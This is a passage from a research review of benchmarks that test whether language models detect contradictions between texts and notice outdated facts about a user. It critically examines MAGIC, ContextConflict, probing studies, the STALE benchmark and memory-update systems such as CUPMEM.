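| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 67.8% | 41.0% | 33.7% |
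| GPT-4o-mini | 85.6% | 70.7% | 54.7% |
| o1 | 87.0% | 36.0% | 30.7% |
| Average | 70.9% | 46.1% | 32.7% |

Requiring a model to detect a conflict in all three attempts gives lower scores than a single attempt would. Let $p$ be the chance that a model detects a given conflict in one attempt. If the attempts are independent, the score is the average of $p^3$ over all pairs. For a score of 46.1%, the average of $p$ could then be anywhere from 46.1% to $\sqrt[3]{0.461} \approx 77\%$. Still, every model scores much lower on multi-hop conflicts than on single-hop ones.

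o1, the only reasoning model in the study, did best on single-hop conflicts but, surprisingly, second worst on multi-hop ones. Lee and colleagues observe that it often detected no conflict in ambiguous cases, such as "A consists of B" against "A has C, and B is not part of C". o1 was right about this example, because A can contain B and C side by side, so the two statements are compatible.

In several of the printed examples, the two passages do not contradict each other. In one pair, the first passage says that the 8th Duke of Beaufort worked in London, and the second says that he died in Stoke Gifford, which is outside London. Plenty of people work in one place and die in another. In another pair, one passage says that a park overlaps two counties, and the other says that the counties have no territory in common. Most pairs of counties share no territory, and a park can still extend into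 both. On such items, a model that reasons strictly would score lower than one that treats any tension as a contradiction.

Three annotators each read 20 pairs and found the conflict 92.5% of the time on average, so people seem to accept many of these looser clashes as contradictions. But o1's score doesn't measure how well it follows a chain until someone removes the pairs that don't really conflict. When o1 reported a multi-hop conflict, it pointed to the right sentences in about 85% of cases, compared with 53% for Llama 3.1 70B. This suggests that o1's misses came more from a high threshold for reporting conflicts than from confusion. MAGIC contains no consistent pairs, so a model that always reported a conflict would get a perfect detection score.

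### Does knowing the fact help?

MAGIC also provides rare evidence on how a model's memory affects its detection of conflicts. Lee and colleagues turned facts from the pairs into questions, such as "Is Barack Obama Sr. the father of Barack Obama?", and asked GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 each question five times. They counted a fact as known if a model answered correctly at least four times and as unknown if it answered correctly at most once. Both models were slightly better at detecting conflicts that involved known facts, although the prompt told them to ignore prior knowledge.

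This conflicts with a simple version of the first view, in which memory mostly interferes with a model's use of the text. A stored fact may make the passage that contradicts it stand out. A model may also know more about familiar people and places in general, which would help it complete a chain of inferences whether or not it had stored the contradicted fact.

The check on what a model knows is weak, though. The right answer in the example is "yes", and if that holds for most of the questions, a model that tends to agree would appear to know nearly everything. Since both passages were in the prompt, the result shows at most that memory helps a model compare two texts, not that the model recalls a stored fact when given only one.

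### What counts as implied

Researchers define explicit and implied conflicts differently, which makes their results hard to combine. The table applies four definitions to a document that says "Messi plays for Inter Miami", read by someone who believes he plays for Barcelona.

| | A conflict is implied if... | Messi at Inter Miami, against Barcelona |
|---|---|---|
| Hou and colleagues | a reader has to reason to see it | Explicit |
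| Lee and colleagues | it runs through a chain of facts (they call it multi-hop) | Single-hop |
| Yang and colleagues | it takes at least two inferential steps | Explicit |
| Chao and colleagues | nothing in the text openly retracts the old belief | Implied |

Chao and colleagues, who study conflicts in an assistant's memory of its user, are the exception. They count a conflict as implied if a new statement makes an old belief untenable but no statement explicitly negates the belief, corrects it or marks it as obsolete. Read literally, this definition covers "Messi plays for Inter Miami" when the old belief is that he plays for Barcelona, because the statement names a different club without mentioning that he has left Barcelona. A model could score well on conflicts of this kind by comparing the two club names.

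The number of steps depends on what counts as a step and on what the reader already knows. The *Lusitania* contradiction takes one subtraction and a comparison. If the comparison isn't a step, the contradiction is implicit by Hou and colleagues' definition but explicit by Yang and colleagues'. In the constructed passage about a free kick in south Florida, a reader who thinks of Inter Miami as "Messi's club" can skip most of the reasoning, while one who doesn't know that David Beckham co-owns the club may never finish it.

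### Many steps, but easier

Yang and colleagues report results that fit poorly with the idea that more steps make a conflict harder. Their dataset, ContextConflict, contains 5,781 samples of conflicting evidence. Three of its six types of conflict have a single right answer:

- *Temporal conflicts* involve statements that were true at different times.
- *Misinformation conflicts* set true evidence against false evidence.
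- *Inferential conflicts* appear only when a reader combines several statements.

The table shows what share of each type the researchers count as implicit, and then the accuracy of four of the seven models they tested.

| | Implicit | GPT-5 | Claude 4.5 Sonnet | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal | 93.5% | 68.0% | 61.9% | 65.7% | 19.5% |
| Misinformation | 37.1% | 61.5% | 54.6% | 38.6% | 27.5% |
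| Inferential | 25.4% | 43.6% | 44.3% | 42.4% | 24.8% |

Six of the seven models did best on temporal conflicts, nearly all of which are implicit, and worst or nearly worst on inferential ones, most of which are explicit. So the number of steps alone doesn't predict how hard a type of conflict is. It could still matter within each type, but Yang and colleagues don't report accuracy separately for explicit and implicit cases.

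The examples suggest why temporal conflicts are easier. In one, the question is which university a researcher called Alvaro Mata attended in 2030. The first piece of evidence puts him at Cleveland State University in the early 2000s. The second, dated December 2038, celebrates his 14 years at Macquarie University. A model has to subtract 14 from 2038 to get 2024, recognize that 2030 falls between 2024 and 2038, and answer "Macquarie". These steps are simple, and the dates show which ones to take. Yang and colleagues added timestamps to much of the evidence in the temporal examples to make the order of events clear.

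The two statements about Mata don't strictly contradict each other, because each is true of its own time, so a model doesn't have to detect a conflict to answer correctly. The same applies to statements made before and after a footballer's transfer, but a fact stored in a model's weights has no date attached. A model that has stored "Messi plays for Barcelona" has no equivalent of "as of 2021" unless it can infer roughly when its training text ends and how long footballers usually stay at a club.

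The smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B, did worst on the temporal conflicts, perhaps partly because it gave more weight to the evidence it read first. Yang and colleagues found that the models relied more on the first piece of evidence when writing summaries. To counter this in Llama, they recorded its internal states as it read each piece of evidence separately, then shifted its state towards the average of these while it answered. Its accuracy on temporal conflicts rose from 19.5% to 38.7%. The same method raised the accuracy of GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, only from 63.2% to 64.1%.

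The low scores on inferential conflicts may have less to do with reasoning than they seem to. In the printed example, a model must judge whether the claim that the Czech choral conductor Miroslav Venhoda loved music is true, false or uncertain. The evidence includes statements that all choral conductors are musicians, that some musicians love music, that people who write books on musical practice often have a strong enthusiasm for it, and that a scholar's interest in liturgical chant can have religious or historical motives. The expected answer is "Uncertain", which is surely right, because statements about what is true of "some" people, or what "often" or "can" happen, don't establish whether Venhoda loved music. But the instructions allow "Uncertain" only if different pieces of evidence lead to conflicting results. These don't conflict, so a model that follows the instructions exactly can't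 give the correct answer. If many of the questions are like this one, even a perfect reasoner would score well below 100%.

### A signal inside the network

A model might register a contradiction internally even if its answer ignores it. Yang and colleagues looked for such a signal with *linear probes*, simple classifiers that read a model's hidden states. They made two versions of every sample, one with the conflict and one without, and recorded the hidden state $h_\ell(x)$ that each version $x$ produced at layer $\ell$. A probe computes

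$$s(x) = w \cdot h_\ell(x) + b$$

where training chooses the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ so that conflicting versions get higher scores. The researchers measured success by the AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen conflicting version gets a higher score than a randomly chosen consistent one:

$$\text{AUC} = P\big(s(x_{\text{conflict}}) > s(x_{\text{consistent}})\big)$$

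A probe that does no better than chance has an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect one has an AUC of 1. In Llama 3.1 8B, probes for most types of conflict exceeded 0.85 in the middle to late layers. They could detect temporal conflicts in early layers, but inferential ones only in later layers. GPT-OSS-20B showed similar trends. Yang and colleagues conclude that the models have a strong internal awareness of conflicts, although Llama 3.1 8B answered only about a quarter of the questions correctly.

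A probe could do well without detecting contradictions, because the researchers made the consistent versions by removing evidence until nothing conflicted. For misinformation, they deleted the false statements, many of which GPT-5 had written. For temporal conflicts, they kept only the evidence that fitted one date. The temporal-conflict samples have 2.26 pieces of evidence on average, so the consistent version must often have had just one. The probe could instead be detecting whether the prompt is long, whether it contains more than one piece of evidence, or whether some of it sounds like GPT-5. Early layers could probably represent the number of pieces, which might be why probes could detect temporal conflicts in those layers.

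A better test would replace each conflicting statement with an agreeing one of the same length and by the same writer. The probe would then have to rely on what the statements mean.

An appendix compares explicit and implicit conflicts, using a different source for each kind:

| | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|
| Inferential | EntailmentBank (science questions): high AUC in every layer | FOLIO (logic problems): lower in the early layers, and falling again in the last ones |
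| Perspective | Perspectrum (statements for and against a claim): high and stable | AllSides (political news): close to chance |

Yang and colleagues take this to mean that models depend on surface signals and struggle when a contradiction requires several steps. That would support the third view, that models can't tell when a new fact matters. The pattern also somewhat weakens the idea that the probes only count pieces of evidence, because the AllSides pairs lost articles in the same way as the others, yet the probe couldn't tell the two versions apart.

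But the datasets differ in much more than the number of steps. AllSides collects articles on one event from left-wing, centrist and right-wing outlets. These articles may differ in emphasis without contradicting one another, so there may be no contradiction for the network to detect.

FOLIO has a more technical problem. The prompt that created its conflicts told GPT-5 to leave the premises unchanged half of the time. If the unchanged problems went into the probe's data, their "conflicting" and "consistent" versions would be identical. With half of the pairs like that, even a probe that recognised every real conflict would reach an AUC of only

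$$\tfrac{1}{2} \times 1 + \tfrac{1}{2} \times 0.5 = 0.75$$

Yang and colleagues don't say whether they filtered these problems out. The appendix gives a reason to suspect that implied conflicts leave a weaker trace in the network, but differences between the sources could also explain the result.

### When the other side is in memory

Most evidence about stored facts comes from texts that state the conflict openly. *Diagnosing Knowledge Conflict in Multimodal Long-Chain Reasoning* (2026) studies models that handle images as well as text, using probes that read each token as the model reasons. It describes a model that first correctly explained that a heart attack is a problem of circulation and a cardiac arrest an electrical one. When the model reached a list of misleading options, the probe's signal for a conflict between memory and text rose sharply. The model then claimed that both conditions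 involved inadequate blood flow.

By that point, though, the model had written down its stored knowledge, so both sides of the conflict were in its context, as they are when two documents disagree. MeLLo creates the same situation deliberately by having a model answer from memory before showing it an edit. Writing out stored knowledge may be a good way to catch implied conflicts, but a model may not do so unprompted, and it has to recall the particular fact that the text undermines.

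WikiContradict could provide a proper test. Sun and colleagues already use its questions to find out which of two answers a model has stored, but they generate new passages to contradict that answer. When the contradiction is implicit, an experimenter could instead use the original WikiContradict passage that conflicts with the stored answer. For the *Lusitania*, a model that had stored the first passage's number of survivors would read only that 1,195 of the 1,959 people aboard died. Asking how many people survived would prompt the model to subtract. Asking whether the passage contradicts anything the model believes would be a harder test, and it would again need consistent passages as a control.

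Experiments by Luo and colleagues give some idea of what to expect. Besides the multiple-choice test, they gave the same five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5, realistic tasks such as drafting a leaflet, using documents that contradicted the models' knowledge of health, economics or psychology. The models flagged a problem nearly every time when the documents were most implausible, but only roughly 25% of the time when they were most plausible. The models rated plausibility themselves, so the ratings may partly measure whether a model had noticed the error. But the two are not the same, because the models sometimes rated a document as fully plausible and still objected when they had to use it.

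Counting only the conflicts mentioned in final answers also misses some that the models noticed. In the multiple-choice version, Gemini 3.5 Flash and the two open models mentioned the conflict much more often in their reasoning than in their explanations to the user, while Claude did the opposite.

All of these false claims were stated outright, and the models still did not comment on most of the plausible ones. An implied conflict is likely to be harder to catch because the text can be entirely believable. Nothing in the passage about Messi's free kick looks wrong, so a model that checks only sentences that seem odd would not check which club he plays for.

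## Does noticing an outdated fact lead a model to act on the new one?

A model can notice that a fact is out of date and still rely on it. It might correctly answer a direct question about whether Messi has left Barcelona, then suggest a weekend in Barcelona to a fan who wants to watch him play. To test for this, an experimenter needs at least two questions about the same change, one about the old fact and one whose answer depends on the new fact.

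Chao and colleagues built their STALE benchmark around such questions. Its outdated facts are about an assistant's user, and the assistant learned them from earlier conversations, not from training. So "stored fact" here also includes what an assistant keeps about its user, either as old conversations in the context or as notes in a separate memory system.

### A broken leg and a cycling commute

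Each of the 400 scenarios places an old statement and a new one among 50 conversations totaling about 150,000 tokens. To fit the researchers' definition of an implied conflict, the new statement must rule out the belief that the old one supports, and no conversation may openly retract that belief.

In half of the scenarios, called Type I, both statements concern the same attribute. For example, a user who lives in Seattle later mentions signing a lease and setting up utilities in Portland. In the other half, Type II, the new statement concerns a different attribute. A user who cycles to work every day later mentions breaking a leg playing basketball, and the model has to work out that this affects the commute.

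Type I scenarios are close to explicit conflicts, because the instructions for generating them require the new statement to mention the new value clearly. Type II scenarios are closer to propagation, because the text gives one change and the model has to infer what else changes with it.

Each scenario comes with three questions, or probes, which the model answers in separate conversations.

| Probe | What it does | Example |
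|---|---|---|
| Direct | Asks whether the old fact still holds | Does the user still cycle to the office? |
| Presupposing | Takes the old fact for granted | Since the user loves cycling to work, which scenic route should they try tomorrow? |
| Task | Mentions neither fact but depends on the new one | How should I get to a meeting at the office tomorrow? |

### Scores on the three probes

The table gives the percentage of probes each model passed. The Claude Opus 4.6 scores come from Chao and colleagues' online repository, *STALE and CUP-Mem*. The Claude Sonnet 5 scores come from Sun and He's *When Memory Updates but Behavior Does Not* (2026).

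| | Gemini-3.1-pro | Qwen3.5-27B | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 5 (excerpts only) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type I, direct | 92.0 | 76.0 | 50.5 | 35.0 | 61.5 |
| Type I, presupposing | 30.0 | 4.0 | 10.0 | 2.0 | 21.5 |
| Type I, task | 71.0 | 39.0 | 42.5 | 29.0 | 63.5 |
| Type II, direct | 69.0 | 42.0 | 21.0 | 9.0 | 29.0 |
| Type II, presupposing | 14.0 | 3.5 | 9.0 | 2.0 | 12.5 |
| Type II, task | 55.0 | 23.0 | 36.5 | 17.0 | 49.0 |
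| Overall | 55.2 | 31.3 | 28.3 | 15.7 | 39.5 |

Sonnet 5 is the newest of these models, but its scores aren't comparable with the others'. Sun and He gave it a few thousand tokens of retrieved excerpts, which contained both the old and the new statement in only 58% of cases, and used a different model as the judge.

Every model did worst on the presupposing probe. This fits the earlier finding that models nearly always follow a false sentence in their context, because here the question presupposes the old fact and comes after the new evidence. A cooperative listener might infer that the leg has healed or that the user has moved back to Seattle. An answer based on that inference would be defensible if the model explained it, and the judge passes any answer that acknowledges the new situation. A model that only recommends a cycling route hasn't shown any such reasoning.

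Chao and colleagues also conclude that a model can recognise a change without applying it, partly because models such as Gemini-3.1-pro and Qwen3.5-27B scored lower on the task probe than on the direct one. This gap is less certain. People checked a sample of 80 task answers from Gemini-3.1-pro and GPT-5.4 and accepted 42, seven of which the automatic judge had rejected. If the judge wrongly rejected one in six good task answers throughout, Gemini's true task scores would be about 85% and 66%, and the second is almost the same as its 69% on the direct probe.

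On Type II scenarios, the order reversed for GPT-5.4 and both Claude models, which passed the task probe more often than the direct one. Models may be more likely to consider the broken leg when asked about getting to the office than when asked about cycling, or they may sometimes give suitable advice without having noticed the change.

### Noticing and acting in the same scenario

Average scores can't tell us how often a model that notices a change goes on to act on it. If $D$ is the share of direct probes that a model passes and $T$ the share of task probes, then the share of noticed changes that it acts on lies somewhere in the range

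$$\frac{\max(0,\,D+T-1)}{D} \;\le\; P(\text{task}\mid\text{direct}) \;\le\; \frac{\min(D,T)}{D}$$

For Gemini-3.1-pro, that is between 68% and 77% on Type I scenarios but anywhere from 35% to 80% on Type II.

*TRACE* (Xiong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the figures needed for a better answer. It turns the Type II scenarios into a team exercise in which one agent reads the old statement and leaves, others read the later conversations, and the first agent returns to answer the probes. With ordinary retrieval, Gemini-3-flash passed both the direct and the presupposing probe in 46 of the 64 scenarios with the earliest old statements. It passed the task probe in 41 of those 46 scenarios (89%) and in 12 of the other 18 (67%).

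Qwen3.5-122B shows a sharper contrast. It passed the task probe in 78 of the 101 scenarios where it passed the other two probes, and in 27 of the remaining 99. So a model that notices a change is more likely to act on it, and usually does. However, Qwen had help from a filter that removes notes it judges outdated, so the filter may have detected some of the changes instead of the model.

In one of the exceptions, a user who was always asleep by 10:30 p.m. later took an evening shift at a bookstore and got home after midnight. With ordinary retrieval, Qwen recognised that the old bedtime no longer applied and refused to guarantee it for every night. But when the user asked whether to accept a rent reduction in return for locking a gate at 10:15 every evening, Qwen discussed whether it was safe to step outside at night and didn't mention the shift.

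These experiments also suggest that the presupposing result may not hold generally. Gemini-3-flash passed at least 64% of the presupposing probes on Type II scenarios with ordinary retrieval, compared with 14% for Gemini-3.1-pro in the original test. The shorter context may have helped, and Xiong and colleagues used a different judge. With the same set-up, Qwen3.5-122B passed only 27% of these probes on a subset of 60 scenarios.

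A related weakness appears when a conflict has no single right answer. *When Personal Memory Has No Single Answer* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and three other models were better at recognising conflicts in a user's notes than at expressing suitable uncertainty or asking the user to clarify.

### Failing with the evidence in view

The assistant may have scored low because it never found the new statement. Chao and colleagues checked this for LightMem, the best of the existing memory systems they tested. LightMem retrieved 20 notes, then answered using GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024.

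| Probe | New evidence retrieved | Failed despite retrieving it |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 77.5% | 56.1% |
| Presupposing | 77.5% | 99.0% |
| Task | 67.8% | 78.6% |

Perfect retrieval would have gained LightMem only a few points. If it had retrieved the new evidence every time but used it no better, it would have passed about 44% of the direct probes, 1% of the presupposing probes and 21% of the task probes. Its actual averages over both types were 37%, 0.75% and 15.5%.

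The order of the retrieved notes may affect which fact the model acts on. When the question presupposed the old fact, the old evidence ranked first in 84.5% of cases and the new evidence in 7.5%. In one scenario, the user had moved from Seattle to Austin, and the model said so when asked directly. But when a question assumed that the user still lived in Seattle, the old note ranked first, the best note about Austin ranked tenth, and the model gave advice about Seattle.

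Retrieval is a serious obstacle for other kinds of question. In *Keep It InMind* (2026), GPT-5-mini applied a relevant fact 84% of the time when the fact was in its context, but less than 15% of the time when it relied on a memory system. Memory systems could usually find the fact if the question asked for it, but not if the question was only indirectly related. *PACE* (Kim, Jang and Kim, 2026) also finds that standard retrieval has difficulty picking out the few facts that make a reasonable-looking request a bad idea. For example, a user might ask to register for an exam that starts too soon after a workshop across town.

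### How far this applies to facts learned in training

In STALE, the model can read both the old statement and the new one, as it can in the tests with two contradictory documents. Changes should therefore be easier to notice than when a retrieved document contradicts the model's training.

Acting on the change may be harder, though, because the text also contains the old fact. In *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026) tested two open models on statements that left out the old fact. They gave the models four numbered statements and told them that higher numbers replace lower ones. One statement gave a false new fact, such as that Thomas Kyd wrote *The Marriage of Figaro*, and the other three were unrelated. Both models gave the new answer to all 74 questions, although many of the old answers, like Pierre Beaumarchais, were common knowledge that the models had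 probably learned in training.

The researchers then replaced one unrelated statement with the old fact. Accuracy fell to 44.6% for Qwen2.5-7B and 87.8% for Qwen3-14B, and every new error was the old answer. These models hadn't answered Beaumarchais because of training alone, but they often did when the context included an outdated sentence. Both the sentence and training probably contribute to the effect, because the old sentence often matches what the models learned in training. Poikarayil and colleagues suggest using unfamiliar names to separate the two.

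This suggests that STALE may overstate how often models keep using an old fact that exists only in their weights. But the new answers in this experiment could be copied from the text, so the experiment doesn't show that models would use them in a task. The Type II scenarios are relevant to that question, because their dependencies come from general knowledge the model learned in training, such as what a broken leg means for cycling.

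### Where the models look

Chao and colleagues also examined attention in Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3.5-27B. For each layer $\ell$, they measured how much attention the words of the question $Q$ paid to the new conversation and to the old one, and took the ratio:

$$r_\ell = \frac{s_\ell(Q \to \text{new})}{s_\ell(Q \to \text{old})}$$

When processing the question, the models attended more to both the old and the new conversation than to their neighbours in the history. This ratio tended to be higher when the models answered correctly, especially in the middle layers. When reading the new conversation, however, they attended little more to the old one than to an irrelevant neighbour. This suggests that the models don't reconcile the two when they read the update, and choose between them only when a question arrives. That fits poorly with the probing results that suggest models register conflicts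 internally.

The evidence is thin, however. Each group contained at most 20 cases, and the researchers left out the presupposing probe because the models passed it too rarely. Attention doesn't fully determine what a model answers, so a higher ratio might accompany correct answers without causing them. The scores also average over every attention head and every word of a conversation, so they would barely change if a single head linked "lease" to "Seattle".

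### Retiring old notes when new ones arrive

If models don't reconcile old and new statements by themselves, a memory system could do it for them as each conversation ends. When new evidence arrived in a memory system called LightMem, the old evidence was among the three closest notes in 60.5% of cases, but the system flagged only 3.3% of those old notes as needing an update.

Chao and colleagues designed a prototype called CUPMEM to make this decision explicitly. It sorts notes into ten areas of a user's life, such as location, health, and routine and transport. When a conversation arrives, it works as follows:

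1. A language model extracts the statements that bear on the user's current situation. "I broke my leg" becomes a note under health.
2. The system updates any existing note about the same thing.
3. It collects other notes that the change might affect. These come from the same area, from areas that common sense connects to it (here, transport) and from a limited search of everything else.
4. The language model decides whether each of these notes still holds, is out of date or needs replacing. If the old note is unsafe but nothing settles the new value, the system marks the current value as unknown.
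5. When a question comes in, the system checks what it presupposes, blocks any outdated assumption and answers from the notes that are still active.

With GPT-4o-mini as the language model, CUPMEM raised the overall score from 8.7% to 68.0%. On Type I and Type II scenarios respectively, it passed 91% and 89% of the direct probes and 78% and 75% of the presupposing ones, but scored only 32% and 43% on the tasks. Its last step may explain some of this gap, since a question about getting to the office contains no outdated assumption to block.

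The weak base model probably explains more. When Xiong and colleagues ran CUPMEM with Qwen3.5-122B on 60 Type II scenarios, it passed 75% of the task probes. It used about two million tokens per scenario, roughly nine times as many as ordinary retrieval.

Sun and He check the answer instead of the notes. They note that an answer can depend on an outdated fact without mentioning it. If a user has moved from Seattle to Austin and asks for weekend ideas, a draft might recommend places near Seattle without stating where the user lives. A checker that looks for false claims in the draft would find little. Even GPT-5.5, used as the checker, identified the outdated assumption in only 38% of answers to task probes, compared with 88% of answers to direct probes and all answers to presupposing ones.

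So they also added a reverse check, which lists what has changed about the user and checks whether the draft is consistent with each change. Combining the two checks and rewriting the faulty drafts raised Claude Sonnet 5's overall score from 39.5% to 68.6%, and a version that also traces each change to dated evidence reached 73.6%. Pointing out the changes led to better answers, which supports the view that models often fail because they don't see that a new fact matters. However, the checks also involved extra model calls, which may explain some of the gain.

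STALE can't show whether such systems discard old facts too readily, because the old fact is outdated in every scenario. A system that always replied "that may have changed" would pass every direct probe. Sun and He tested their own system on facts that hadn't changed, and the version that scored 68.6% wrongly flagged between 5% and 58% of them, depending on the kind of case. The later version wrongly flagged at most 5%, but it caught 87.5% of real changes, down from 97.5%. Interpreting CUPMEM's high scores requires a similar test on unchanged facts.

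### A scorpion in a boot

Some scenarios may not contain a real contradiction. To illustrate Type II, Chao and colleagues describe a user who has grown used to life in Portland and later finds a bark scorpion in a boot after relentless dry heat drove it indoors. Bark scorpions live in the deserts of the American Southwest, so the user may have moved, but could also be on holiday or staying with relatives. The new statement therefore doesn't rule out the old belief, which the benchmark's own definition requires it to do.

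The way the scenarios were written encourages such cases. The prompt for Type II scenarios tells the language model to act as a mystery novelist who plants innocent-looking clues. Members of the research team then reviewed every scenario and rejected those that rested on "loose logical association" or on evidence too weak to overturn the old belief. The scorpion scenario suggests that their standard was fairly lenient. Other scenarios give stronger evidence for the inference, such as one in which a user who sees friends twice a week starts a night-shift rotation that leaves only one free evening.

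Loose scenarios matter less on the direct probe, where an answer passes if it recognises that the old fact is *possibly* no longer valid. "You may have moved somewhere hotter" would pass, and the scorpion is enough evidence for that answer. Loose scenarios also cannot explain why GPT-5.4 passed only 9% of the direct probes on Type II, since Gemini-3.1-pro passed 69% on the same scenarios.

The objection is stronger for the task probe, where the answer must fit the new situation and the judge fails anything too generic. Suppose the user with the scorpion asks how to prepare the house for the coming season. A careful assistant might ask where the user lives now, or give advice for both climates. Both are sensible responses to uncertain evidence, but the judge could fail either one for not assuming that the user now lives in the desert.
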